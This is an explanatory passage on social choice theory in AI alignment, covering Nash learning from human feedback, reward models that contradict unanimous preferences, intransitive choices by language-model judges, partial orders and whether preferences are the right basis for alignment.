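Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, a training method from Google DeepMind, approximates maximal lotteries. The method replaces the reward model with a model that takes two answers and predicts how many people would prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle because it doesn't give each answer a fixed score. The AI system trains against an opponent, often a version of itself, and each is trained to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its answers.

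Gölz and colleagues prove that this method has the best possible worst case, about β/2, even when developers keep the trained model close to the original. In controlled experiments by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, it followed majority preferences better than RLHF and was less affected by irrelevant alternatives.

Liu, Long and colleagues argue that Nash learning also protects minority views, because a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows. This protection may be weak when there are only a few answers. At least 636 of the 720 prompts in *TASTE* had a Condorcet winner, and for those prompts the lottery would always choose the winning image, even if two of the five designers disliked it. Choosing at random is also easier to justify for a favourite colour than for the dose of a medicine.

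### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count gives the preferred answer more points. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model can still score the other answer higher. This can happen because a reward model calculates scores from features of the answers, so changing one score changes others.

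Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how the counterexample works. We can make it concrete by calling its two features length and friendliness:

| Answer | Length | Friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose 60% of annotators like length and friendliness equally, and rank A first, then B, then C. The other 40% want short answers and don't care about friendliness, so they rank the three in reverse. Since every pair splits 60 to 40, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are equally spaced. A is one unit longer than B and just as friendly, so one unit of length is worth one step. B is one unit longer and one unit friendlier than C, but the gap is still one step, so the model gives friendliness no weight.

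Suppose we add a near-copy of each answer, and the copy of C, called C′, is slightly friendlier and shorter. Everyone prefers C′ to C, because the first group likes the extra friendliness more than it minds the lost length, and the second group likes the shorter answer. But the model has learned to reward length, so it scores C′ lower. The comparison between C and C′ is in the training data, but the two answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly hardly affects the overall fit.

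More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks. They also find that, under some further assumptions, a linear model respects unanimity if the training pairs differ in every direction equally often and by equal amounts. This suggests that choosing the pairs more carefully could help, although the model can still contradict consistent majorities.

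*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, published in October 2026, presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the usual linear model does, on both artificial and real data. Running it efficiently with many answers remains an open problem.

The failure to respect unanimous preferences can matter even though large groups of annotators rarely agree completely. Some developers have people or AI models judge answers by a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If we treat each principle as a voter, unanimity is much more common, and a reward model could favour an answer that is worse than another on all three.

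### Cycles inside a language model

AI models that act as judges also produce cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open models to compare pairs of items, varying the wording and the order of the options. The models had to choose the funnier joke, the larger city, the isotope with the longer half-life, or the person a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

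No single ranking with random noise could explain the inconsistencies. A mixture of several internally consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better. Regenwetter and colleagues similarly suggested that the rankings of Tversky's students may have changed between sessions. Pooling a model's answers can therefore make it look intransitive even if it follows a consistent ranking each time.

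The researchers suggest that the different rankings reflect different values that the models absorbed from their training data. But some of the rankings may reflect different kinds of error, since it took the equivalent of almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's choices about city populations, where there is a correct answer. The explanation is also incomplete, because the researchers found only one ranking for Gemma 3 12B in three of the four tasks, yet its choices were still more intransitive than random noise would explain.

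### Leaving some pairs unranked

A method can leave some disagreements unsettled by producing a partial order, which ranks only some pairs of answers. The strictest version ranks one answer above another only if everybody does. In the colour example, it ranks red above green but does not rank blue against either. The result is always transitive if everyone's own ranking is.

A lower threshold ranks more pairs but can allow cycles. In a cycle of k answers, any one person's ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of the k preferences, so at least one of them is shared by at most (k − 1)/k of people. With four answers, any threshold above 75% therefore rules out cycles.

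In *TASTE*, Zhu and colleagues report that the designers were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs and split 4 to 1 on another 36.1%. If we required at least four of the five to agree, we could rank these 53.4% directly and avoid every cycle. If four designers prefer A to B and four prefer B to C, at least three hold both preferences, so we can also rank A above C with majority support. The remaining pairs would stay unranked, including many 3-to-2 splits that we would need a reward model to rank.

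A single score can't express a partial order, because any two scores are either equal or different, and equal scores mean that the answers are equally good. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to train several reward models whose combined choices match the level of disagreement in the data. A developer could then treat one answer as better only if all the reward models agree. If they don't, the system could show several answers, let users choose a viewpoint or look for a statement that most people accept. These options don't remove the disagreement, but they let users see it.

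### Are preferences the right starting point?

Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should draw on this theory openly. Anyone who trains a model on feedback from people who disagree has to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Social choice theorists have long studied such decisions. The colour example supports this view, since developers may be using Borda's method without knowing it.

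*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that preferences are a poor representation of what people value. Two annotators may choose the same answer, one because it is kind and the other because it is accurate, and the comparison doesn't record their reasons. Some values may also be incomparable, in which case a complete ranking misrepresents them. The paper instead proposes aligning AI systems with standards suited to their roles, such as general assistant, and having the people affected negotiate those standards.

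These people will disagree about the standards too, and will need a way to reach a decision, as a supporter of social choice can point out. But it matters that they are deciding on rules, because people who negotiate a rule can give reasons for it and make exceptions, which an annotator choosing between two answers usually can't. For a favourite colour, there may be nothing to consult except preferences. A medical answer can be wrong even if most annotators prefer it because it is reassuring, and a better way of counting their votes won't correct it.
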